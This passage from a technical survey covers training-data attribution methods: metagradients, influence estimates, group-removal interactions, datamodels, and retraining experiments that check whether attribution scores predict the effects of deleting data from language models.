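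MAGIC's score is nearly perfect when 1% of the data are removed and clearly lower at 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute the fall to curvature in how the target depends on the example weights. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured part of this decline in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, using 300 retrained models for each removal size. For exact metagradients on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. Both predictions use the same derivative, so the drop comes from extrapolating it linearly to a larger removal.

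A language model with 92 million parameters showed no such drop, scoring 0.995 at 1% and 0.996 at 5%. Gentle fine-tuning may explain much of that result. Chen and colleagues trained from a fixed checkpoint for only 256 steps, on 2,048 passages of children's stories and with a very low learning rate, so the parameters probably stayed in a region where the model responds almost linearly. The result does not show that removing 5% of a pretraining corpus would be as predictable. Every removal in both papers was also random, and removing a coherent group of the same size could make the response much less linear.

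### Smoothness and cost

Even an exact derivative predicts poorly if it changes sharply when the example weights change slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require smooth training, in which a small change to the example weights causes only a small change in the metagradient. Doubling a small reduction in an example's weight should then roughly double the resulting change in loss. Many standard training routines don't meet this requirement, and no additive method can predict well for those routines.

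Developers can often find a smooth variant, though it may take work. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside a square root in the Adam optimizer to keep the metagradient from growing too large. Developers can also train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The estimate then ignores whatever the model learned from the data in those steps, which matters if the goal is to trace everything a corpus contributed.

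The backward pass requires earlier training states, and storing all of them would take too much memory. The REPLAY algorithm stores only a few and recomputes the others as needed. In practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute for one test example as training the model. On CIFAR-10 that took 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of test examples, so a hundred would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs, while the compute for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows.

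MAGIC is therefore worth the compute when there are many candidate groups and few targets, because one metagradient gives a prediction for every possible group. For a single group already chosen, retraining once without it takes less compute and gives the actual effect on every target. Mlodozeniec and colleagues follow the derivative forward through training, which would also cover every target for one group but still requires processing the whole training run.

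*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each one. This lets it replace thousands of updates with a few matrix calculations. It accounts for the course of training with less computation than exact differentiation, but the derivative it produces is also an approximation.

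### Sharing the cost between test examples

Chen and colleagues' method, published in September 2026, uses the linearity of differentiation to reduce the number of backward passes. A backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of test losses returns the same weighted sum of their metagradients, and it takes no more compute than a pass for a single test example. The average loss on a whole test set is a weighted sum, so computing its exact metagradient takes only one pass.

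The metagradients of individual test examples can be estimated by measuring a limited number of mixes. Each estimate is the closest combination of those measurements, and finding it takes one additional forward pass per mix. MAGE and SPELL are two proposed ways to choose the mixes. MAGE minimises the total squared error over all the metagradients, while SPELL gives every test example equal importance, which suits the LDS.

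For 500 test images from CIFAR-10, 100 mixes chosen by SPELL gave an LDS of 0.45 with 1% of the training data removed, compared with 0.91 for 500 exact metagradients. For 500 test examples on the language model, 100 SPELL mixes gave 0.55, compared with 0.995. SPELL therefore kept about half of the score with a fifth of the backward passes. Random mixes gave 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and 0.45 on the language model. Chen and colleagues did not test TRAK or EK-FAC, so it is unclear how much better 100 mixes are than these methods, which need less compute.

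The two ways of choosing mixes also show that estimates can be accurate in size but not in rank. On CIFAR-10 with 100 mixes, MAGE had a relative error of 0.16 and an LDS of 0.34, while SPELL had a relative error of 0.78 but a higher LDS. This can happen because metagradients vary enormously in size between test examples. In a set of 1,000 test images, the quarter with the largest metagradients accounted for 99.2% of the total squared size, so a method can get the total nearly right even if its estimates for most of the images are poor.

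## Whether tests on random subsets carry over to coherent groups

MAGIC, which uses exact metagradients, predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly when a random 1% of the training data was removed. But deletion requests usually target a particular author, website or subject, so the examples they cover tend to resemble one another.

If a wrong derivative causes most of the error, an exact one should work nearly as well for a coherent group as for a random one. If missing interactions cause most of it, even an exact derivative should fail on coherent groups, because a first-order prediction only adds up the members' individual effects. Anyone who uses only the ranking can accept errors in the size of the predicted effects, but still needs the groups to be in the right order.

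### Redundancy and cancellation

The ten B examples in the ridge regression were redundant: each looked dispensable because the others stood in for it, so their separate effects added up to far too little. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, work out the size of this shortfall for a linear regression that contains c copies of one example:

joint effect ÷ effect of removing one copy = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

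Here h is the leverage of each copy. Adding up exact leave-one-out effects would give a ratio of c, but the true ratio is always larger and grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. For the ten B examples, where h is 1/11, the true ratio is 100 instead of 10.

Removing two examples can also change the target less than removing just one of them. Suppose we fit a straight line by least squares to eight readings. The readings are −10 and 0 at position −1, four 0s at position 0, and two 4s at position 1. The target is the line's height at position 0, which is −0.25 before any removal.

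| Readings removed | Change in the target |
|---|---|
| The −10 | +1.05 |
| One 4 | +0.05 |
| One 0 at position 0 | −0.04 |
| The −10 and one 4 | +0.92 |
| The −10 and one 0 at position 0 | +1.19 |

While the −10 is present, the line is steep and passes just above the 4s, at 4.25, so removing a 4 raises the line. Without the −10, the line passes below the 4s, at 3.2, so removing a 4 lowers it. This is an example of cancellation, in which the −10 hides the 4s' upward pull on the line.

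Redundancy and cancellation both appear in the exact formula that Hu and colleagues give for removing any two examples from a linear regression:

[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(a₁ + a₂) + h₁₂·q] / [(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) − h₁₂²]

The a's are the exact leave-one-out effects, and h₁ and h₂ are the leverages. The cross-leverage, h₁₂, measures how much the label of one example moves the model's prediction for the other, and q is the influence estimate that the pair would have if the two examples swapped residuals. The h₁₂² term in the denominator enlarges the joint effect. The h₁₂·q term in the numerator can have either sign, and it causes cancellation when its sign is opposite to that of the rest of the numerator. For the −10 and one 4, the h₁₂² term raises the sum of the separate effects from 1.10 to 1.15, and the h₁₂·q term then lowers it to 0.92. If h₁₂ is zero, the joint effect is exactly the sum of the separate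 effects.

### Searching for the most influential group

Hu and colleagues study how to find the set of at most k examples whose removal changes the target most. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the usual shortcut is to score each example once and take the top k. This uses influence only to rank examples, which is the use that Koh and colleagues defend.

The shortcut can fail in linear regression even when k is 1. An influence estimate is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − h), so it can place an ordinary example above a high-leverage one that matters more. Scoring by exact leave-one-out effects solves that problem but still fails for larger groups. With redundancy, it can prefer a few examples with large separate effects to a cluster whose joint effect is larger. With cancellation, it can pick two examples that partly undo each other, like the −10 and the 4 above, which have the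 two largest positive effects in that dataset. (The other 4 ties for second place.)

Hu and colleagues prove that these failures can occur, but their theorems don't show how often real data produce them. They assume that nearly all the labels fit a linear rule exactly, and they choose the target to make the analysis tractable, though the failures persist for a range of similar targets.

Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed a remedy in 2021, which is to refit the model after each removal and score the remaining examples again. In the example of the eight readings, this procedure first removes the −10. Under the new fit, removing a 4 would now lower the line and removing a 0 at position 0 would raise it, so the procedure finds the best pair. Hu and colleagues prove that re-scoring solves such cases of cancellation for pairs if the most influential single example belongs to the best pair.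 Re-scoring can still fail under redundancy, when an example outside the best pair has the largest separate effect, because the procedure removes that example first and never restores it.

In their experiments, re-scoring found groups with larger average effects than one-pass scoring at every group size they tried. The models were a linear regression on the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a small neural network on MNIST. For the network, they averaged over five trained models to reduce noise and approximated the repeated retraining because doing it in full would have taken too much computation.

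### How small a missed group can be

In their study of masking, Huang and colleagues set the task of finding any small group whose removal reverses the sign of the coefficient, which is easier than finding the best group. Analysts might care about such groups because a few observations can change a study's conclusion. In a 2020 paper, Broderick, Giordano and Meager found that dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households from a microcredit trial produced a statistically significant result of the opposite sign.

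A method passes if refitting the regression without the points it selected reverses the sign. The table lists the cases where Huang and colleagues found that at least one method failed. In each case, removing the listed points does reverse the sign.

| Data | Points to remove | Coefficient before and after | Influence scores | Exact leave-one-out scores | Re-scoring with exact effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
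| One distant outlier | 1 of 1,001 | about 1 to about −1 | fails | passes | passes |
| Small subpopulation with its own trend | 10 of 1,010 | 0.52 to −0.99 | fails | fails | passes |
| Main data with almost no spread | 10 of 1,010 | 7.40 to −1.04 | fails | fails | passes |
| Gene activity in mouse cells | 172 of 65,539 | 0.536 to −0.003 | fails | fails | passes |
| House prices and pool size | 3 of 340 | 207.78 to −6.66 | fails | fails | passes |
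| Measurements of sparrows | 1 of about 130 | −0.69 to 0.399 | passes | passes | passes |

(Other methods, designed specifically for least squares, failed in the sparrow case.) The most striking result is from the gene data, where the methods could remove up to 656 cells, almost four times as many as necessary, and the two that scored each cell once still chose the wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues also prove that adding up exact leave-one-out effects can miss a group's effect entirely. As two neighbouring points move together away from the rest of the data, this sum shrinks to zero, while the actual effect of removing both points approaches a value that need not be small.

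The clumps of outliers in these data are redundant, yet re-scoring found all of them. Each removal makes the remaining members of the clump look more important, so it selects them next. The theoretical failure of re-scoring requires a competing example that ranks first at the start. Huang and colleagues could not find a realistic case of this, although artificial ones exist. They recommend re-scoring, which took 76 seconds on simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 variables, compared with a fraction of a second for a single pass. In a neural network, each refit during re-scoring would be a training run.

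The decisive points in all these datasets have extreme leverage, and Huang and colleagues note that a plot of the data would reveal them. They caution that such points may matter less in other kinds of model. The results show that a missed group can be very small. But these results come from searches for the worst group, and someone who asks for a book to be deleted doesn't choose it for its effect on a coefficient.

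### Removing one source or every source

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (October 2026) tests groups that share a function by retraining neural networks on each subset. It compares datamodels, which are fitted to the results of many retrainings and predict the outcome from a list of the groups included in training. A linear datamodel gives each group a fixed number and adds up the numbers for the included groups, so its predictions are additive, like influence estimates.

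In the main task, a small transformer must follow a chain of three additions modulo 31, such as 2 → 6 → 13 → 16. Symbols stand for the amounts to add, and the model must learn what each one means. The training data come in 24 removable groups. In each chain, two of the three symbols are taught only by these groups, and three groups supply identical examples of each of those two symbols. The ideal model therefore succeeds on a chain if at least one of the three groups remains for each of the two symbols.

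The paper trained transformers on random subsets that included each group with probability one half, and measured the log probability of the correct final answer. The table gives errors for datamodels fitted to 1,024 subsets. The second column gives the squared error on new random subsets as a fraction of the variance. The last two columns give the root-mean-square error, in units of log probability, of the predicted effects of removals from the full collection.

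| Datamodel | Random subsets | One group removed | All three groups for a symbol removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 1.184 | 2.741 |
| With all pairs | 0.348 | 0.962 | 2.125 |
| With selected terms of up to three groups | 0.271 | 3.136 | 6.292 |
| Kernel regression | 0.257 | 1.011 | 2.100 |
| Tensor train | 0.071 | 0.559 | 1.395 |

The tensor train gives each group two small matrices, one for when the group is present and one for when it is absent, and multiplies the appropriate ones in order. This lets the effect of one group depend on all the others without a separate parameter for every combination. The tensor train had about half the error of the linear model on both kinds of removal.

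Removing one group leaves the pool of training examples unchanged, because two other groups supply the same examples. A perfect predictor of leave-one-out effects would therefore give every group a score of zero. The sum of those scores would also be zero, implying that removing all three groups has no effect, but the model then loses a symbol it needs.

The third datamodel in the table had less than half the linear model's error on random subsets, but more than twice the linear model's error when a whole source of knowledge was removed. As the number of subsets used to fit it rose from 256 to 1,024, its error on random subsets fell from 0.859 to 0.271, while its error on removing all three groups rose from 3.780 to 6.292. Choosing between the two datamodels by their accuracy on random subsets would therefore have meant picking the worse one for deletion.

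Some of that failure probably occurred because the datamodels also had to extrapolate to larger training sets. The random subsets held about twelve groups on average, whereas the removals started from all 24. The third datamodel was already far off when only one group was missing. A fair test of coherence would keep the amount of remaining data the same.

The task also contains more redundancy than most real collections. In the paper's experiments with Qwen2-7B, an open language model fine-tuned on subsets of facts about sport and music, a tensor model explained 67% of the variance in new outcomes and a linear one explained 58%. For a classifier of news articles, linear and tensor models estimated the contributions of the training groups about equally well. None of these experiments tested influence estimates. A linear datamodel learns its scores from actual retraining, so its errors show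 how inaccurate an additive form can be even without a faulty gradient or Hessian.

### Why a sum can fit random subsets so well

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, explain when a linear predictor should work. Suppose each training example enters the training set independently with probability p, and average the outcome over training noise. Any such outcome can be written exactly as a constant, plus a term for each example, plus a term for each pair, each triple and so on, with all the terms uncorrelated over random subsets. The best linear predictor keeps the constant and the single-example terms. Its mean squared error is the sum of the squared weights of everything else:

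error of the best linear predictor = Σ (weight of S)², over all sets S of two or more examples

The linear predictor is therefore accurate on average over random subsets when the interactions between examples are small in total. Saunshi and colleagues argue that this is likely if the outcome is stable, that is, if two models trained on different but overlapping random subsets behave similarly. Terms that involve many examples change easily when the subset changes, so a stable outcome cannot depend on them much.

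They estimated the error for 1,000 test examples by comparing neural networks trained on overlapping subsets. For almost half of the examples, the interactions made up less than a tenth of the outcome's mean square. The fit was worst for examples near the decision boundary. This measure makes the fit look better than it is, because the mean square includes the constant term. If a model always classifies an image correctly by a similar margin, the image counts as well fitted even if the linear terms explain none of the small variation in that margin.

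The same analysis explains how a predictor can be accurate on random subsets and wrong about a particular group. For a group of m examples, Saunshi and colleagues bound the gap between the actual effect of deleting it, averaged over random subsets, and the linear prediction:

gap ≤ (1 − p)^(−m/2) × √(error of the best linear predictor)

With p = 0.5 and a group of 20 examples, the factor is 1,024. A random half of the data omits all 20 about once in a million draws. A predictor can be badly wrong about those draws and lose almost no average accuracy, and an LDS computed from 100 subsets would almost certainly include no such subset. The bound is a worst case, and a particular group may fall far below it.

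Saunshi and colleagues describe a case where the gap does grow exponentially. A model classifies a test example correctly if more than half of a set of related training examples is present. When p is well above one half, nearly every random subset contains more than half of them, so removing one rarely changes the prediction, but removing most of them does.

The choice of target can remove the problem. If the probability of the right answer follows a smooth S-shaped curve as related examples accumulate, its log-odds rise in a straight line, and adding up the separate effects gives the exact joint effect. Removing the first few examples barely changes a probability that has leveled off near 1, but it does lower the log-odds. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why earlier work on linear datamodels, which used a margin similar to log-odds as the target, found that effects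 grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples removed, or more slowly.

### A test with groups of equal size

MAGIC's near-perfect scores were measured against actual retraining, so a linear predictor with the right terms is nearly enough to predict the effect of small random removals. Removing a random 1% of the data takes, on average, one example from a cluster of 100, and the other 99 still provide much the same information. Ignoring redundancy between examples therefore causes little error. A linear predictor can get a high LDS only if the retrained models behave almost additively on the subsets tested. Hu and colleagues ask whether a high LDS reflects better attribution or only agreement with an additive assumption that may be wrong, but this doubt is better directed at the choice of subsets than at the score itself.

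The examples of failure don't settle the question for neural networks either. Hu and colleagues' theorems and Huang and colleagues' tests concern linear regression, and the transformer experiment used a task with built-in duplicates. Heo and colleagues retrained neural networks without groups of similar examples, while Ilyas and Engstrom removed random ones and used a different estimator and different amounts of data, so their results aren't directly comparable.

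To find out whether tests on random subsets carry over to coherent groups, researchers could test one estimator on one model, such as an image classifier, using random and coherent groups of the same size.

1. Fix all the randomness in training, and compute exact metagradients for the chosen targets, so that a wrong derivative cannot explain a failure.
2. Pick 50 coherent groups, such as images of one kind of object or from one source, and draw a random group to match the size of each.
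3. Retrain without each group, and compare the predicted and actual effects in magnitude as well as in rank.
4. Repeat with only half of each coherent group removed.

The last step would help identify redundancy. If the prediction is accurate for removing half a group but far too small for removing all of it, the remaining half was compensating for the loss of the other. In the ridge regression, the prediction was much more accurate for removing five of the B examples than for removing all ten.

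On CIFAR-10, the 100 retrainings in step 3 would take between five and eight hours on a single GPU, since Ilyas and Engstrom's figures imply three to five minutes per training run. Rubinstein and Hopkins's results on cat and dog images already show that the choice of groups matters for logistic regression. If it matters as much for neural networks, even with an exact derivative, then a high score on random subsets is weak evidence that the estimates will be accurate when a topic is deleted. If the errors are similar for random and coherent groups, the random tests are a fair guide, and the effort should go into computing the derivative accurately.

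## What retraining language models has shown

MAGIC's near-perfect scores on GPT-2 and Gemma-2B came from removing random examples. Other researchers have retrained language models without the highest-scoring examples, without every sentence that shows a certain point of grammar, or without an entire corpus. They tested whether influence scores rank removals correctly, or whether the highest-scoring examples matter more than others, but they did not test whether the predicted effects are the right size.

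### The first checks on large models

Grosse and colleagues made influence estimates practical for large language models in 2023. Until then, the largest models anyone had applied them to were vision transformers with 300 million parameters. The team validated their method, EK-FAC, against slower iterative ways of computing the same estimate. The agreement between the two suggests that EK-FAC handles the inverse Hessian well enough, but not that retraining would give the predicted result. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ruis and colleagues later applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

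Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence estimates on several tasks and found that they did poorly in most settings. Two of their explanations, errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and fine-tuning that may not have converged, match gaps that Bae and colleagues had measured in smaller networks. They think a more fundamental problem is that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. Two studies from 2026, both of which measured behaviour, reported similar failures in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

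### Leaving out whole corpora

The test closest to deleting a corpus is in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024). They pretrained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on eight corpora that included Wikipedia, Hacker News and two collections of books, then trained it again without each corpus in turn. In one version of the experiment, every corpus supplied an eighth of the 320,000 training sequences. In the other, the shares ranged from 5% to 30%.

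Isonuma and Titov kept the number of training steps fixed, so when they removed one corpus, text from the other seven replaced it. They therefore measured the effect of replacing a corpus, which is not quite what an influence estimate predicts. They preferred this design because plain removal makes large corpora look important just for their size.

The targets were the losses on toxic statements, gender-biased sentences and false answers to questions. The table gives Pearson correlations between estimated and actual effects. The first two rows are for ordinary influence estimates, which differ in how they approximate the inverse Hessian.

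| Method | Toxic, equal sizes | Biased, equal sizes | False, equal sizes | Toxic, unequal sizes | Biased, unequal sizes | False, unequal sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence (Arnoldi) | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.34 | 0.58 | −0.36 |
| Influence (LiSSA) | −0.04 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
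| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Isonuma and Titov's own method, UnTrac, trains the finished model to do worse on one corpus and records how much the test loss changes. UnTrac-Inv instead trains the model to do worse on the test set and records how much the loss on each corpus changes, so a single run covers all the corpora.

Eight removals are too few for a significant correlation. Isonuma and Titov therefore split each test set into between 4 and 13 parts and averaged the correlations, but all the parts share the same eight removals, so the averages are still uncertain. The comparison also put ordinary influence at a disadvantage, because the Hessian came from only 256 training examples, EK-FAC was not among the methods, and UnTrac's settings were chosen using results on the toxic statements, one of the three tests. Still, the table shows that influence estimates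 of this quality can't be trusted to rank whole corpora, even in a small model.

Isonuma and Titov suspect that influence estimates go wrong because they extrapolate too far. An influence estimate is equivalent to a single step of UnTrac with Newton's method as the optimizer, and UnTrac did badly when they stopped it after one step. This is consistent with the effect of removal being too far from linear for one step to capture. But the choice of optimizer mattered about as much. Replacing Adam with plain gradient ascent lowered UnTrac's correlation on the toxic statements from 0.42 to −0.15.

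A smaller experiment suggests that approximating the Hessian is a source of error. Isonuma and Titov fine-tuned T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, on four sets of 256 examples and left out each set in turn. Two sets were for a task similar to the test task, and two were for an unrelated one. Leaving out the similar sets had the larger actual effects. On one group of tasks, the Arnoldi version of influence ranked both similar sets above the unrelated ones, while the LiSSA version ranked both below them. The two versions use the same formula, so the different rankings must come from how each approximates the Hessian.

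### 2,550 runs of GPT-2

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a much more careful test on single examples in *LoRIF*. Their method, also called LoRIF, estimates influence by storing each example's gradient in a very compact form. They compared it with LoGRA, an earlier method that compresses gradients with random matrices, much as TRAK does.

1. Take 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text, and pick 50 of them at random before computing any scores.
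2. Train GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on all 1,024 passages. Then train 50 more models, each without one of the chosen passages.
3. Repeat with 50 random seeds, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs. Within each seed, use the same initial parameters and the same batches, so that only the missing passage differs.
4. Average the actual effects and the influence scores over the seeds, and compare how they rank the 50 removals for each of 487 test passages.

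The mean Spearman correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. This test doesn't remove groups, so interactions within a group can't explain the weak agreement. The likely causes are a poor approximation of the derivative and any noise left after averaging over 50 seeds, but the result doesn't show how much each contributes. The narrow 95% interval for LoRIF (0.385 to 0.408) accounts only for the choice of test passages, so a different set of 50 removed passages could give a correlation well outside it.

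The rankings were about as good for random halves of a much larger dataset, the 232,585 passages of WikiText-103. The LDS was 0.39 for EK-FAC, 0.34 for LoRIF and 0.31 for LoGRA. Comparing compressed gradients without the Hessian gave 0.06, so most of the ranking accuracy on this task depends on the Hessian.

Li, Le and colleagues also deleted training passages from the full dataset based on their scores. For each of ten test passages, they removed either the highest-scoring training passages, which should help the model most, or the lowest-scoring ones. They retrained with three seeds and measured the model's perplexity on the test passage. Perplexity rises as the model predicts the text less well. The table shows the average change in perplexity when passages were chosen using LoRIF's scores.

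| Passages removed | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The experiment included no runs with random passages removed for comparison, and a smaller training set also meant fewer training steps. But both columns lose the same number of steps, so the gap of more than 17 points in the last row must come from which passages are missing. This is good evidence that the estimates can separate helpful from unhelpful text even when a quarter of the data is removed. However, comparing the two ends of the ranking is the easiest test. Comparing groups near the middle, or two topics with similar scores, would be harder.

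Removing 128 passages raised the perplexity by about 0.007 per passage, and removing 58,146 raised it by about 0.0002 per passage. The effect per passage is expected to shrink as the group grows, because a larger group includes lower-ranked passages. Li, Le and colleagues did not compare these changes with the sums of the scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well a sum predicts the size of the effect. Choosing passages by LoGRA's scores gave similar changes. LoRIF's advantage was at most 0.4 points, and for the smallest group it was not distinguishable from zero.

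### Removing influential examples from fine-tuning data

Perplexity is a simple function of the loss, which influence estimates are built to predict. Results have been much worse when the goal was to change a model's behavior.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether models admit that a question can't be answered. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then used EK-FAC to estimate how each training example affected the average log-likelihood of suitable replies to 300 such questions. From these estimates, they picked the 2.5% of examples predicted to most encourage abstaining and the 2.5% predicted to most discourage it. They retrained after deleting each set, doubling its weight, or rewriting its responses, and did the same with random sets.

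Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak and unstable effects on how often the models abstained, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Other weights also gave no consistent trend. Rewriting the examples' responses so that all or none of them abstained shifted the abstention rate in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples in the same way.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests with OLMo2-7B, an open model. The table gives scores on one of their ten benchmarks. A higher score means safer behaviour, and the unmodified model scored 0.792.

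| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to help refusal | Predicted to hurt refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the examples estimated to help gave the same result as deleting those estimated to hurt, although the first should have lowered the score and the second should have raised it. Rewriting the examples had large effects, but it adds new demonstrations of the behaviour to the training set, so it does not test a prediction about removal, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Together, the results suggest that the estimate found prompts relevant to the behaviour but did not predict what the original responses contributed. Its advantage over random selection was also uneven, since random examples did almost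 as well on this benchmark when rewritten to comply.

One possible reason for the failure is the mismatch that Li, Zhao and colleagues described. The estimate predicts a small change in the likelihood of certain replies, whereas the tests measure how often a model abstains or refuses. Another possible reason is that the remaining 97.5% of the data may teach the same behaviour.

Rosser and Lee reported a similar result for larger removals in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on about 25,000 examples and picked seven behaviours that appeared afterwards, such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored every training example with EK-FAC and several other methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing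 random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say such things less often. Refusal was the exception, and the best methods for it were a language model that read each example and a simple classifier on the model's internal activations.

To check that the methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee built a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They used each method to choose half the mixture to remove, then retrained on the rest.

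| Method | Share of the risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the comparison of activations did, but left twice as many harmful answers. The examples that it missed may have been the more damaging ones, although differences between training runs could also account for some of the gap. Random removal took away half the risky examples and still left three quarters of the harmful answers, which is what redundancy would produce. (It also removed half of the ordinary conversations, which may have been holding the behaviour back.)

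Rosser and Lee think that most of the other behaviours were already in the model before fine-tuning. OLMo-3 had an earlier stage of training on instructions and worked reasoning, and fine-tuning it on coding problems alone brought out, to some degree, every behaviour except refusal. When they started from a version without that stage, removing the top-scoring examples worked somewhat better. If their explanation is right, no ranking of the fine-tuning data could have identified the cause, because the relevant examples were in the earlier training data, which they did not score.

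Rosser and Lee's model was rough, which makes small changes hard to see. It gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version of OLMo-3. They removed the markers for bold text from training examples and found that the model used bold as often as before. However, a commenter on their post attempted a quick replication and found that removing the markers did reduce the use of bold if one chose the right examples.

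### Whether high-scoring examples contain the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to establish that a group of examples had taught a model something before they checked the influence scores. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of English text, with and without every sentence that showed one of four points of grammar. One was the use of words such as "anymore", which is acceptable in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". They tested each model by checking whether it gave the correct sentence in such a pair a higher probability.

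For the word group that includes "anymore", the largest model chose correctly in 86% of pairs. Filtering lowered this by 32 points to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. At 1.3 billion tokens and above, filtering reduced accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four constructions. The fourth, which covers sentences such as "there are few cars", was easy to learn, and the filter may have missed some instances. The researchers used only one seed, so small differences are weak evidence, such as the 3.6-point rise in accuracy on reflexive pronouns when these were filtered out at 68 million tokens.

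They then scored a sample of 5 million sentences with three approximations of influence, measuring how much more each sentence supported the correct version of a test pair than the incorrect one. For each pair that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, they looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences. With the largest model, up to 86% of these sentences contained the relevant construction for "there are few cars", up to 51% for two of the others, and at most 30% for reflexive pronouns. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, did best on all four. For reflexive pronouns, ordinary keyword search found the construction every time.

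The low figures are weaker evidence against the method than they seem, because many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the construction. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Retraining without the filtered group shows that the group matters, but it does not show that the other sentences are irrelevant. However, the method depended on having both sentences of the pair. When the researchers used only the correct sentence, which is all an ordinary user would have, the scores did not reliably find the right construction for reflexive pronouns or for words like "anymore".

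Facts were harder to trace. Sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, made up at most 35% of the top ten in the main corpus and 26% in a model trained on Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences K-FAC selected mentioned only one half. All these scores use gradients scaled to the same length. This scaling favoured very short sentences, and it means that adding up the scores of a group would not predict the effect of removing it.

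### Many documents that state the same fact

A corpus usually repeats important facts, and Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how repetition affects the scores. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents stating it. In one task, a made-up function always returned the same made-up value. They used 50 facts, varied the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50, and trained three models for each setting. For a fact with N documents, the score was the share of those documents ranked in the top N.

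For TRAK, this share fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. For EK-FAC, it fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents formatted like the test question, TRAK found almost none of the right documents and EK-FAC also did worse. Increasing the number of different facts had much less effect than increasing the number of documents per fact.

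They trace much of the problem to the loss. Language models train on cross-entropy, which is −log p for a token that the model gives probability p. Its gradient is

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

so it almost vanishes when the model is already confident. With p = 0.99, the factor is 0.01, a fiftieth of what it is with p = 0.5. The ten B examples in the ridge regression looked unimportant for the same reason, since each had a residual of only 1/11. Averaging over a whole document weakens the signal further, because only a few of its tokens state the fact.

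Yu and colleagues dropped the factor (1 − p) by taking the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)), and scored each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens. For a simple comparison of gradients, with 50 documents per fact and the misleading documents included, the share found rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with the ten tokens alone, 0.35 with the log-odds alone, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the average gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

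With the first change, the score is no longer an influence estimate. Removing a document removes its whole cross-entropy gradient, including the factor, so a score without the factor does not predict the effect of removal even to first order. It could still be the better guide for a group of redundant documents.

A test with actual removals supports this. On FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark for tracing facts to their sources, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained with eight seeds, and measured how far the model's accuracy on the facts fell. For the largest removal, switching to the log-odds raised the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% with TRAK. Making both changes raised it from 30% to 46% with EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% with the comparison of gradients. The results show which documents are worth removing together, but the experiment did not test whether any score predicts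 how far accuracy will fall.

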